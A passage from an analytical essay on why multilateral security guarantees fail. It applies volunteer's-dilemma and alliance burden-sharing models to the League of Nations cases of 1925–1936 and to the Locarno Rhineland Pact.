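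Preparations also take time, and an enemy may strike before they are complete. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, model two prospective allies that need time to put their alliance into effect and a common enemy that may attack while it still has the advantage. The allies can sometimes avoid this by offering concessions, or by limiting the alliance's strength or how fast they build it up. Benson and Smith find this pattern in the 1990 negotiations that brought a united Germany into NATO. The Soviet Union received large loans, and the agreement limited the number of NATO troops. A guarantor that spends on preparations to reassure a beneficiary may therefore have to limit them to avoid provoking the attack it wants to deter.

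Fearon's models concern a leader signalling to one opponent. They leave out the problem that arises when several guarantors have made the same promise and each can hope another will keep it.

### Waiting for another guarantor

Sometimes one guarantor's response is enough. One navy may be able to reopen a strait, or one large buyer to ruin a violator's export trade. The sanctioners' dilemma is simplest in these cases, because each guarantor would prefer somebody else to act.

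Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this situation as a game. Each of *n* players gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They choose simultaneously, without knowing what the others will do. A lone guarantor would therefore always act. With two or more, the best choice depends on what the others do. A guarantor should stay out if another will act, and act if nobody else will.

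The game has one equilibrium in which all the guarantors behave alike. Each acts with the same probability, and none can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Let *x* be the probability that any one guarantor stays out. If a guarantor acts, it receives *b* − *c* for certain. If it stays out, it receives *b* unless all *n* − 1 others stay out too, so on average it receives *b*(1 − *x*ⁿ⁻¹). Guarantors will mix the two choices only if they are equally good, which means that

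*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *x*ⁿ⁻¹), and so *x*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

The probability that one guarantor stays out is therefore (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The probability that all *n* stay out is

*x*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table shows the results when acting costs half as much as the benefit, so that *c*/*b* = 0.5.

| Number of guarantors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---:|---:|---:|
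| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

As the number of guarantors grows, each becomes so much less likely to act that the group becomes less reliable. The chance that none of them acts rises toward 50%, the ratio of cost to benefit, but stays below it.

The effect can be large enough to undo deterrence. In the earlier example, the guarantors had to be about 50% likely to act to deter the violator. If *c*/*b* is 0.6, the chance that at least one acts is 64% with two guarantors and 47% with five, so two would deter the violator but five would not.

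The probabilities can represent governments' uncertainty about one another as well as random choice. Each government may know what it will do while the others can only guess. Diekmann's main assumptions are stricter: all the guarantors have the same costs and benefits, they cannot communicate, and they decide only once.

### Why it helps to name a leader

The game has other equilibria, in which exactly one guarantor acts and the rest stay out. Diekmann (1993), who includes the punishment of broken norms among the game's applications, notes that players usually can't reach these outcomes without coordination. Each guarantor would prefer that another act.

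A treaty can settle who acts by naming a leader. If the other guarantors expect the leader to respond, they stay out. The leader knows that no one else will act, so it acts whenever *b* is greater than *c*. With ten guarantors and *c*/*b* = 0.5, the chance of no response falls from 46% to zero.

The leader doesn't lose by this arrangement, because it receives *b* − *c*, the same average payoff each guarantor could expect when all of them were guessing. The others now receive the full *b*. In practice, a government may still refuse the role, hoping to persuade another to take it.

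When guarantors differ, one may take the lead even if no treaty clause names a leader. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) make this point in the title of *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. A neighbour with a strong interest in the beneficiary, or a great power that can respond easily, is an obvious candidate.

If guarantors rely on a leader whose government then changes, and *c* comes to exceed *b*, the leader will stay out and the others may not have prepared to replace it. Diekmann's basic game leaves out this risk. The problem is worse if the leader is also the violator, as Greece's part in the Cyprus coup suggests.

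Penalties for individual default can also help. Suppose each guarantor has a stake of 20 and loses 10 by acting, which again gives a ratio of 0.5. If every guarantor that stays out loses 3 in reputation, even when another has acted, the net loss from acting falls to 7 and the ratio to 0.35. The chance that none of ten guarantors acts drops from 46% to 31%. This is a practical argument for several obligations, which bind each guarantor individually, because under a vague collective promise it is hard to tell which government has defaulted.

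### What changes when the game is more realistic

Governments can watch one another, so they rarely all decide at once whether to act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) analyzes players who can see what the others do and must decide how long to wait before volunteering. A late response may be enough in a trade dispute, but after an invasion, delay gives the violator time to fortify what it has taken, and acting becomes harder the longer the guarantors wait.

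In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012), larger groups fail more often even though only one of those who volunteer has to act. This suggests that fear of wasting effort when several respond together does not fully explain why guarantors hold back.

The result is different if responders lower one another's costs. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, give the example of patrols against pirates, where each navy can cover a smaller area when more navies join. They set the benefit at 1 and the cost to each of *k* volunteers at *c*ᵏ. If *c* is 0.5, the cost is 0.5 for a lone volunteer, 0.25 each for two and 0.125 each for three. The chance that nobody acts is then 11% with two guarantors, 20% with five and 23% with ten, about half as high as in Diekmann's game. If *c* is low enough, though, adding guarantors makes a response more likely.

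Guarantors' costs may also differ, with each guarantor knowing only its own. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that as the group grows, the chance of success may then rise over some sizes and fall over others. The average member always does at least as well in a larger group, partly because the group is more likely to include someone with very low costs. But a beneficiary cares more about whether anyone comes to its aid than about the guarantors' welfare.

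Coordination among some guarantors can help even if they cannot all agree. Konrad (2025), in *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma*, divides the players into teams that can coordinate internally but not with one another. If coordination costs nothing, the number of teams determines the combined payoff. For example, ten guarantors might form two blocs of five, each of which weighs the cost of a response against the benefit to all its members. If the cost is half the benefit to a single guarantor (*c*/*b* = 0.5), it is a tenth of the benefit to a bloc. The chance that neither bloc acts is then 0.1², or 1%. This assumes that each bloc can decide as one government would, which would be difficult for five sovereign states.

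Some people also volunteer more readily than the basic game predicts. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a group except one member received a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help that person, and the group needed only one donor. Participants had thirty seconds to volunteer and could ask in advance to do so at the first possible instant. The share who wanted to be first ranged from 15%, when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, to 36%, when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donor's name. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that a minority of this size is enough to overcome free-riding when a group needs only a few volunteers.

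Governments sometimes want credit for leading too, so the effect of recognition suggests that public thanks may be worth offering. But people's willingness to give up $4 in a laboratory is poor evidence of whether governments will send soldiers to war. Even when nobody else could help, raising the cost from $1 to $4 in the experiment increased the share of people who refused from about 20% to 40%.

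### When everyone has to join

Other responses fail if one guarantor stays out. An arms embargo may achieve little if one supplier keeps selling, and a treaty may require a unanimous decision before anyone can act. Lord Derby read the Luxembourg guarantee as binding the guarantors only if they all acted together.

A guarantee that requires every guarantor to act can be unreliable even if each one is likely to act. If each of ten guarantors is 90% likely to act, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten act is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 90% chance that all ten act, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

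In a volunteer's dilemma, a guarantor stays out because it hopes another will act, but when everyone is necessary, it stays out because it fears another won't. For example, a guarantor with *S* = 12, *R* = 3 and *K* = 10 may have to move before it knows what the other nine will do. If each of them is independently 90% likely to join, all nine will join 39% of the time. Its own participation therefore saves 4.6 of its stake on average, and avoiding default adds 3. The total of 7.6 is less than *K*, so the guarantor stays out, although it would have acted alone if that had been enough.

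A leader can start such a response but can't complete it. Requiring fewer guarantors helps more. If any eight of the ten are enough, rather than all ten, the chance of success rises from 35% to 93%, provided each is still 90% likely to join. But each guarantor then matters less, because its choice decides the outcome only when exactly seven of the other nine join, which happens 17% of the time. Some free-riding returns, so the rule works best alongside a penalty for each guarantor that defaults.

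All these calculations assume that guarantors decide independently, which is a strong assumption because they may read the same intelligence, face the same threat and follow the same ally. If they always made the same decision, ten guarantors would be only as reliable as one, at 90%.

### Who pays for the common defence

Guarantors also decide how much to contribute, often years before a violation. An alliance's forces are a public good for its members because each member benefits whether or not it pays, and protecting one more costs the others little. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) observe in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that once NATO was ready to defend France and Germany, the extra cost of defending Belgium from a Soviet attack was negligible.

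They assume that each ally buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring what it is worth to the others. Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the table below, which uses invented values, Little Atlantis values each unit of defence half as much as Big Atlantis does. Each unit costs 9, whichever country buys it.

| Unit of defence | Value to Big Atlantis | Value to Little Atlantis | Value to both |
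|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy three units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy one. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys three, but Little Atlantis buys none, because those three already give it more protection than it would have bought for itself. The alliance has too little defence, because a fourth unit would be worth 12 to the two countries together but neither will pay 9 for it.

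This extreme result depends on ignoring what Olson and Zeckhauser call income effects. A country that gets free protection has more money left, and may spend some of it on extra defence. The small ally then contributes something, though usually less than its proportional share.

Olson and Zeckhauser's evidence came from 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Larger economies tended to spend larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The tendency remained when they allowed for income per person, but it was far from uniform. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

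NATO members paid for shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, according to negotiated percentages, so a country could not obtain more of it entirely at another's expense. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 imply that the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and paid 74% of their military spending, but only 37% of the infrastructure costs. The smaller members had another reason to contribute, since much of the construction took place in Europe and the host countries kept the facilities. These figures therefore do not show how much of the difference came from cost-sharing.

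In the Atlantis example, cost-sharing solves the problem. If Big Atlantis pays 6 of every 9 and Little Atlantis pays 3, both want the fourth unit and neither wants the fifth. Olson and Zeckhauser also suggest that smaller allies could form a union, which would have a larger stake and so more reason to contribute. Konrad's teams improve the outcome of the volunteer's dilemma for a similar reason.

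Unequal states may struggle to agree on what percentage each should contribute. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, imagines four farmers who share an overgrazed pasture. If each has four sheep, they can easily agree to keep three each. If one has an elephant instead, each farmer proposes a rule that favours himself, and they never reach an agreement. Guarantors could argue in the same way over whether to base contributions on population, wealth or closeness to the threat.

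*A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* (Boyer, 1990) lists four assumptions of Olson and Zeckhauser's model: defence benefits every ally without being used up, the allies decide without consulting one another, they produce only one public good, and all are equally efficient at producing it. Real alliances violate all four. One ally may provide bases while another supplies intelligence, and allies bargain constantly over spending.

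Bargaining may not help the largest member. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that a great power cannot credibly threaten to abandon a small ally if losing it would strengthen their common enemy, so a small state risks little by refusing to pay more. Zeckhauser recalls that RAND, where he and Olson did the work, had asked them for an argument to persuade America's allies to spend more. Their superiors were disappointed to learn that the existing pattern of spending was what one would expect from national self-interest.

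Large contributors may get more in return than the model allows. Critics cited by E-International Relations, an academic website, note that high spending can give a state influence over its allies, support its defence industry and provide forces it can use for its own purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted the last point and concluded that a decline in unity need not weaken an alliance, because allies that distrust one another may keep larger forces than friendly ones. The extra forces help only if they are available when a violation occurs. Portuguese troops in Angola, for example, added to NATO's total strength but were far from central Europe.

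The incentive to free-ride can also disappear in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more allied protection. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that a country in an all-out war may use any relief its allies provide to strengthen its defences further. Guarantors far from a violation are unlikely to feel that much danger and are the most tempted to leave the response to others.

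## Why did the League of Nations' guarantee fail?

After the First World War, governments tried to ensure that distant states would help a country under attack. Britain and the United States promised to defend France against Germany, and the members of the League of Nations promised to protect one another against any aggressor. The promise to France never took effect. Aggressors tested the League's promise several times, and it worked once, against a small country.

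### The guarantee that France never received

At the peace conference of 1919, France wanted to detach the left bank of the Rhine from Germany. It settled for a ban on German troops and fortifications there, backed by British and American guarantees. On 28 June, Britain and the United States signed treaties promising to come immediately to France's help if Germany attacked it without provocation.

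The three leaders had approved the British text the day before. According to *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919), published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, an American draft required the approval of the League's Council, where one member could have blocked the treaty. The drafters had just removed that veto by letting a majority approve the treaty in the British version. But Article II of the British text gave the United States a veto, because the British treaty would "only come into force" when the American one was ratified. The minutes record no objection from the French premier, Georges Clemenceau.

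Britain ratified its treaty guaranteeing France's security, but the American Senate rejected the wider peace settlement in November 1919. In March 1920, David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, told the Commons that he still had no intention of withdrawing, though an American refusal would create "a new situation" (Hansard (1920)). The Senate never considered the American guarantee to France, and both countries' promises lapsed.

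Britain had some reason for the condition, since it didn't want to face Germany without American help. But France had already given up its claim to the Rhineland and could not take back that concession. If the two treaties had been independent, France would still have had one guarantor after losing the other.

Britain offered France a guarantee of its own in 1922. According to the Office of the Historian's *Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*, opposition in the French parliament brought down Aristide Briand's government before it could accept. His successor, Raymond Poincaré, refused a one-sided guarantee, and Britain saw no need for a French one in return. France turned to Poland, Czechoslovakia and other smaller allies.

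### What the members of the League promised

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, came into force in January 1920. In Article 10, members promised to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against external aggression. The Council, a small body with the great powers as permanent members, would "advise" on how to do so (Office of the Historian, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*).

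Article 16 was firmer. If a member broke its promises to seek a peaceful settlement and went to war, it was automatically deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members, which had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. But the Council could only recommend what military forces each member should contribute.

The trigger for Article 16 was narrower than it looked. Members promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration or the Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war. If the Council could not agree on a report, Article 15 let each member take whatever action it thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice". An aggressor willing to wait, with one supporter on the Council, might therefore start a war without triggering Article 16, though seizing territory would still breach Article 10.

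Most League decisions needed the agreement of every member present. Article 15 excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute, but Article 11, which covered threats of war, did not, so in practice an accused state could block a decision against itself.

Governments soon began to loosen Article 16. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, describes how they argued over who should decide whether a breach had occurred. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia, a new state with hostile neighbours, wanted the Council to decide and to order sanctions. The Dutch and British delegates wanted each government to judge for itself. Sweden feared that a great power facing a blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its own trade.

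The British and Dutch view prevailed. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly, in which all members sat, adopted nineteen resolutions on sanctions, which *Economic Sanctions* in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, gives in full. The fourth resolution made it "the duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a state had broken the Covenant. Members that found a breach still had to act, and the Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan. But a government that wanted to stay out could now do so by finding no breach, much as a partner in the Triple Alliance could decide that its ally had provoked the attack.

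The resolutions also slowed punishment. Members were to try economic pressure before war and could tighten it in stages. They were to cut off civilian food supplies only if other measures were clearly inadequate, and some members could have more time to comply. These rules were humane and practical, but an aggressor could expect mild sanctions at first.

Canada tried to limit Article 10 as well, because it did not want the Council deciding when Canadians would fight. An official account held by the National Library of New Zealand shows that some delegates wanted each state to judge even whether aggression had occurred. A 1923 resolution would have let each member decide how much military help to give. It failed because the vote had to be unanimous and Persia voted against it, but governments could see how little support there was for a stricter reading of the article.

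### Two attempts to tighten the duty

The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923, which never took effect, declared aggressive war an international crime. It gave the Council four days to name the aggressor and then allowed it to decide on economic and military measures. It did not require states to fight on another continent, and it let groups of neighbours make closer defence agreements. In return, all signatories were to reduce their armaments.

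The League of Nations' *Treaty of Mutual Assistance*, a collection of governments' replies, shows why the guarantee failed. In a letter that The Spectator (1924) dates to 5 July, Britain complained that nobody had satisfactorily defined aggression. It also doubted that help would arrive in time, because armies could not plan together without knowing their enemy or their partners. British naval staff calculated that honouring the treaty would take more ships, which defeated the purpose of a disarmament agreement.

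Two of Britain's other objections conflicted. It called the guarantee precarious because each state had to consent before its forces were used, yet it also objected to turning an advisory Council into "an executive body with very large powers". Giving the Council the power to order help would have met the first objection but strengthened the second, because it would also have bound Britain, which wanted to remain free to refuse.

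Canada doubted that its people would let the Council decide matters that their parliament now decided. Germany, still outside the League and disarmed by the peace treaty, pointed out that a single friend of the aggressor could block the unanimous vote needed to help the victim. To prevent this, Finland proposed that a majority decide who the aggressor was and that, if the Council could not agree on a response, any state be allowed to carry out measures that two-thirds of the Council had recommended.

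As in the earlier example of ten guarantors, dropping the unanimity requirement would have made it much easier to get permission to act, but it would not have obliged any member to act.

Support came mainly from states that expected to need help. By late July 1924, Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia were broadly in favour, while the United States and the Soviet Union had refused (Hansard, 1924). Lord Cecil, one of the League's British founders, told the House of Lords that nobody could have faith in the League if its members would not contemplate force against a determined aggressor (Ashburton Guardian, *Mutual Guarantee*, 1924).

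The Geneva Protocol of 1924 offered a simpler way to define an aggressor. States would accept compulsory arbitration, and a state that refused it and went to war would be presumed the aggressor. The Council would then call on the signatories to impose sanctions at once. On 2 October the delegates of 48 states approved the Protocol with no abstentions, and ten signed before the meeting closed, according to papers at the National Library of New Zealand.

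Britain changed government a month later. On 12 March 1925 the new Conservative foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, announced that Britain would not sign the Protocol. Papers Past's *Protocol Rejected* reports that Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India had also refused. Chamberlain stressed the "powerful economic communities outside the League". If the United States kept trading with an aggressor, sanctions would be much less effective, and if the British navy tried to stop that trade, Britain would have a quarrel with Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation* (1925) records that the British ambassador had raised the danger of embarrassment with the American secretary of state in January. Canada, with its long American border, worried even more.

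Chamberlain's speech felt to the central European delegates like "the pronouncement of a death sentence", according to an Irish memorandum in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy. He preferred special arrangements for particular dangers, and in October 1925 Britain guaranteed Germany's western borders in the Locarno treaty.

The 1924 Geneva Protocol would have made it easier to identify an aggressor, but it could not have brought the United States into a blockade or given Britain a stronger reason to fight for Poland. Still, when Britain publicly rejected the Protocol, potential violators learned that the League's strongest naval power would not make its obligations more automatic.

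### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

Three days after the Locarno negotiations ended, Greek and Bulgarian border guards exchanged fire near the Bulgarian town of Petrich. New Histories (2011) tells the popular story that a Greek soldier had run across the border after his dog. TIME's *Greece War Averted* reported at the time that each government blamed the other's sentries.

On 21 October Greece gave Bulgaria 48 hours to apologise, punish those responsible and pay 2 million French francs. It did not wait for the deadline. A cable of 22 October in Papers Past reports that Greek troops with artillery had already crossed the border and held three Bulgarian posts, although EBSCO, a reference publisher, dates the incursion to the 23rd. Bulgaria, which the peace treaty had largely disarmed, appealed to the League on the 23rd.

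The Council met in Paris on 26 October. Briand, who chaired the meeting, separated the urgent task of stopping the fighting from the slower one of finding out who had started it. The Council then gave both governments 24 hours to show that they had ordered their troops home and 60 hours to confirm that the troops had withdrawn (Papers Past's *League in Action*). The next day, the Greek delegate replied that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement. Briand called this reply unsatisfactory (Papers Past's *League's Terms*). Greece announced on 29 October that its troops had left.

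A commission under the British diplomat Sir Horace Rumbold then found Greece responsible for the invasion, and Greece paid Bulgaria about £45,000 in compensation.

All four steps from violation to punishment worked. The Council did not need a full inquiry to see that Greek soldiers were in Bulgaria, so Briand's procedure removed the most likely cause of delay. Britain, France and Italy also had little to lose by acting, because Greece's long coastline was exposed to their ships and none of them wanted a Balkan war just after Locarno. The Council never had to impose sanctions, so the case is weak evidence of whether members would have accepted the losses from imposing them.

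Greeks had reason to think that enforcement of the rules depended on who broke them. In 1923, after gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil, Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. A conference of Allied ambassadors, working outside the League, settled the affair largely on Italy's terms, and Greece had to pay. New Histories suggests that Greece used this precedent as the basis for its demands on Bulgaria. The Council succeeded in 1925 against Greece, which could not threaten the Council's members in return.

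### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

Japan was a permanent member of the Council and the strongest naval power in East Asia. It owned a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and kept troops there to guard it. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of that force blew up a short stretch of the line, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered any of this, but it did not reverse the occupation.

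China appealed to the League on 21 September under Article 11. On 30 September the Council accepted Japan's assurance that its troops would withdraw as soon as Japanese lives and property were safe. The troops advanced instead. On 24 October thirteen Council members voted for a resolution calling for a withdrawal by 16 November, and Japan voted against it. Because Article 11 did not exclude the accused state from voting, Japan's single vote defeated the resolution.

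In December the Council agreed, with Japan's support, to send a commission of inquiry under Britain's Lord Lytton. By the time its members reached Manchuria in April 1932, Japan had set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo. In their report, published in October, they rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and found that Manchukuo did not rest on a genuine independence movement. But they also stressed how unusual Japan's treaty rights in the region were, and proposed self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty.

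The Assembly adopted these findings on 24 February 1933, more than seventeen months after the explosion. China had by then also appealed under Article 15, so Japan's vote against the findings no longer counted. The members agreed not to recognise Manchukuo and set up a committee to follow events. A month later, according to the Office of the Historian, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, complaining of "gross errors" in the Assembly's view of the Far East.

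The League took more than a year to condemn Japan's actions in Manchuria, partly because of its rules and partly because governments found the delay convenient. Neither China nor Japan had declared war, which let members avoid saying that Japan had "resorted to war" under Article 16. But better rules for judging aggression would probably not have saved Manchuria. When the Assembly finally condemned Japan, no member imposed sanctions, so the decision whether to act mattered more than the judgement.

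Britain and France would have risked a lot by acting against Japan, and they had little at stake in the dispute. Three days after the explosion, the depression forced Britain off the gold standard. Its naval base at Singapore was unfinished, and its trade and colonies in Asia were within Japan's reach. The United States, one of Japan's main trading partners, was outside the League. In January 1932 it declared that it would not recognise Japan's gains, but it would not join an embargo. Each month of delay gave Japan more time to strengthen its hold on the territory it had taken.

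### Abyssinia, 1935 to 1936

Italy's attack on Ethiopia, which Europeans usually called Abyssinia, was much less ambiguous. After a clash in December 1934 at Walwal, near Italian Somaliland, Ethiopia took the dispute to the League. The Council encouraged arbitration while Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, spent most of 1935 shipping an army to East Africa. His troops invaded on 3 October.

Four days later the Council found that Italy had gone to war in violation of the Covenant. Around fifty governments accepted the finding within the week, but Austria, Hungary and Albania, all close to Italy, refused to take part in sanctions. The members formed a committee to coordinate the sanctions, which took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion.

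The sanctions were broader than anything an international body had tried before. Participating states stopped selling arms to Italy, cut off loans and credit, and banned almost all imports of Italian goods. They also stopped supplying materials including rubber, tin, nickel and aluminium, though Winston Churchill later remarked that aluminium was almost the only metal Italy produced more than enough of.

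The League's sanctions against Italy left out oil, coal and steel. The committee had started with goods whose supply League members controlled, because the United States, which was not a member, could replace much of the oil, coal and steel they withheld. The stronger reason for hesitating over oil was that Mussolini had signalled he would treat an embargo as an act of war, and British ministers were unsure that France would help if he attacked the British fleet.

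Britain also left the Suez Canal, the shortest route to the war, open to Italian troopships. An 1888 convention protected passage through the canal in peace and war, but lawyers could have argued that League members had agreed in Article 20 that the Covenant overrode earlier obligations between them. Closing the canal would have cut off the Italian army more surely than any trade measure, but Britain would have had to stop the ships by force.

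The sanctions did hurt Italian trade. League members refused to buy Italian goods, which deprived Italy of the foreign currency it needed to pay for supplies. Its imports were worth about a fifth less in 1936 than in 1935, though this is only a rough measure of the sanctions' effect, because they were in force for only about half of 1936 and the Italian government was restricting imports anyway. Italy made up some of the shortage by selling gold, and in December 1935 it collected wedding rings from its citizens in a patriotic campaign. The sanctions took effect slowly, and Mussolini only needed to hold out until his army had won.

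An oil embargo might have been faster. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that one would take effect in three to three and a half months if every member joined and American exports stayed at their earlier level. By that estimate, if the embargo had begun with the other sanctions on 18 November 1935, Italy would have run short of oil by early March, two months before its troops took the Ethiopian capital. An embargo begun in mid-February would have been too late. According to Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, Mussolini said in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. That is much shorter than the experts' estimate, and by then Mussolini had reason to exaggerate the risk he had taken.

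Members were due to discuss oil at the end of November, but Pierre Laval, the French premier, had the meeting postponed. On 8 December he and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, agreed on a settlement to offer both sides. Italy would have received large parts of Ethiopia and economic control of a wide zone in the south, while Ethiopia would have gained a strip of land leading to the sea. French newspapers published the plan the next day.

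British voters had reason to feel cheated. In an unofficial ballot earlier that year, more than ten million people had supported economic sanctions against an aggressor, and the government had just won an election promising to stand by the League. The outcry forced Hoare to resign on 18 December. In the terms of the earlier model, the government did face a penalty at home for breaking its promise, but it could limit that penalty to the loss of one minister. It dropped the plan but did not adopt an oil embargo in its place.

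Italian forces used poison gas and entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936. League members saw little point in continuing sanctions after the conquest and lifted them on 15 July.

The League knew immediately that Italy had invaded Ethiopia, and took four days to judge the case. Most members decided to act, but their response was too weak. They chose measures they could bear themselves, and Italy could bear them too. Mussolini was almost certain to be punished, but he expected to lose less than he thought an empire was worth. By November, backing down would also have meant admitting defeat in a war he had already begun.

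| Case | From attack to verdict | Response | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece and Bulgaria, 1925 | About 4 days to a demand for withdrawal | Deadlines, then an inquiry and compensation | None |
| Manchuria, 1931–33 | More than 17 months | Non-recognition | Judgement, then the decision to act |
| Abyssinia, 1935–36 | 4 days | Partial economic sanctions after 46 days | Strength of the response |

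### Can collective security work at all?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the League's difficulties were inherent in collective security. It requires each state to treat an attack on any other as a threat to itself, and to trust that others will do the same. Since no state can be sure that others will, each has to look after its own position first. In his view, governments will often disagree about who the aggressor is, hesitate to punish a friend, and leave the burden to others. They will be especially unwilling to fight where they have no interests of their own. He also warns that a state that relies on the system and neglects its own defences will be in serious trouble when the system fails.

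Charles and Clifford Kupchan defend collective security in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991) and in a later reply to Mearsheimer. They argue that it should be compared with ordinary balancing, not with an ideal as critics do. Under balancing, each state arms itself and finds allies against the threats it perceives, and this often fails too. An institution can add to balancing by sharing information, setting expectations and bringing in states that would otherwise have stayed out. If some members default, those directly threatened can still form an alliance, so the worst case should be about the same as having no institution. For collective security to work, the Kupchans add, the other states together must be able to stop any one state, and the great powers must broadly accept the existing order.

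Both sides can cite the 1925 clash between Greece and Bulgaria. Mearsheimer can point out that the three great powers wanted a quiet Balkans and risked little by giving orders to Greece. The Kupchans can reply that Bulgaria, a small state, brought its case before those powers and within days obtained a deadline for the invader to withdraw. The Kupchans' conditions for collective security were also met, since Greece was weak and the powers agreed.

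The Manchurian crisis supports Mearsheimer's claim that states won't fight for distant interests, but it is poor evidence that the League made matters worse, because the United States and the Soviet Union, both Pacific powers outside the League, were free to balance against Japan in 1931 and neither did. Mearsheimer's warning about relying on such guarantees is better supported, since Chinese commanders avoided a general battle while their government appealed to Geneva. Yet China was divided by civil war and might have held back anyway, so it is hard to say how much it lost by trusting the League.

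Abyssinia is the most revealing test, because each side gets something wrong. Dozens of states with no stake in Ethiopia gave up trade with Italy, including Yugoslavia, for which Italy was a leading customer. They would have been very unlikely to do so without the Covenant. Mearsheimer's argument therefore holds much better for war than for economic sacrifice. Sanctions began to risk war when they involved oil or the Suez Canal.

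But the Kupchans' fallback, ordinary balancing, also failed. France wanted Italy's help against a rearming Germany, and Britain did not want to lose it either, but their duties under the Covenant conflicted with this aim. They might have kept Italy's friendship by doing nothing, or saved Ethiopia by doing much more. The sanctions they chose angered Mussolini without stopping him. He may have moved towards Hitler anyway, but the quarrel gave him a reason, and it left Britain and France with one partner fewer against Germany. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, the two guarantors of Locarno were Britain and Italy, and Britain was imposing sanctions on Italy.

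## Why did the Locarno guarantors not act in the Rhineland in 1936?

No Locarno guarantor tried to remove the German troops who marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, even though the treaty's terms made it a stronger guarantee than the League Covenant. The treaty covered one part of Europe, bound each guarantor separately and did not let the accused state block a verdict with its vote.

### Two routes to a response

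In October 1925, delegates from seven countries agreed on a group of treaties at Locarno, Switzerland. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* gives the text of the most important one, usually called the Rhineland Pact. Germany and France promised never to attack or invade each other, and so did Germany and Belgium. All five signatories guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium.

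The guarantors also pledged to uphold the Versailles ban on German troops and fortifications in the Rhineland. The demilitarised zone covered all German territory west of the Rhine and a 50-kilometre strip to the east. While the zone remained demilitarised, Germany could not mass an army on the French border, and French troops could enter western Germany with little to stop them.

Article 4 required a state that alleged a breach to take it to the League's Council at once. If the Council agreed, each signatory would "come immediately to the assistance" of the injured state. If the breach was flagrant, a guarantor had to help without waiting for the Council once it was satisfied that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. The need for immediate action had to arise from the crossing of a frontier, the outbreak of fighting or "the assembly of armed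 forces in the demilitarised zone".

The Council route left a guarantor little discretion, but it was slow. Guarantors could act faster under the emergency route, which apparently let each of them decide whether there was an emergency. An invasion of France would have been an easy case, but it was harder to say whether German soldiers returning to barracks in German towns were committing aggression.

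France would also have taken a legal risk by responding alone. Article 2 of the treaty let it use force against a breach of the demilitarized zone only if the breach was an act of aggression and required immediate action. If others judged that Germany's breach did not meet these conditions, a French advance would itself have violated the treaty.

### A promise to both sides

Britain and Italy had promised to protect France and Germany from each other. In 1923 French troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. The UK Government historians' *What's the context?* (2015) explains that if France did this again, Britain and Italy would have to come to Germany's aid.

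Britain had to remain impartial between France and Germany, which made it hard to prepare a response. The historian Carolyn Kitching, in an extract in Perlego's *Locarno Treaties*, asks how Britain could draw up military plans without knowing whom it would fight or with whom it should plan. Britain had made the same complaint about the League's draft treaty of 1923. Locarno reduced the number of possible enemies, but British officers still could not plan with the French for a war against Germany and remain impartial.

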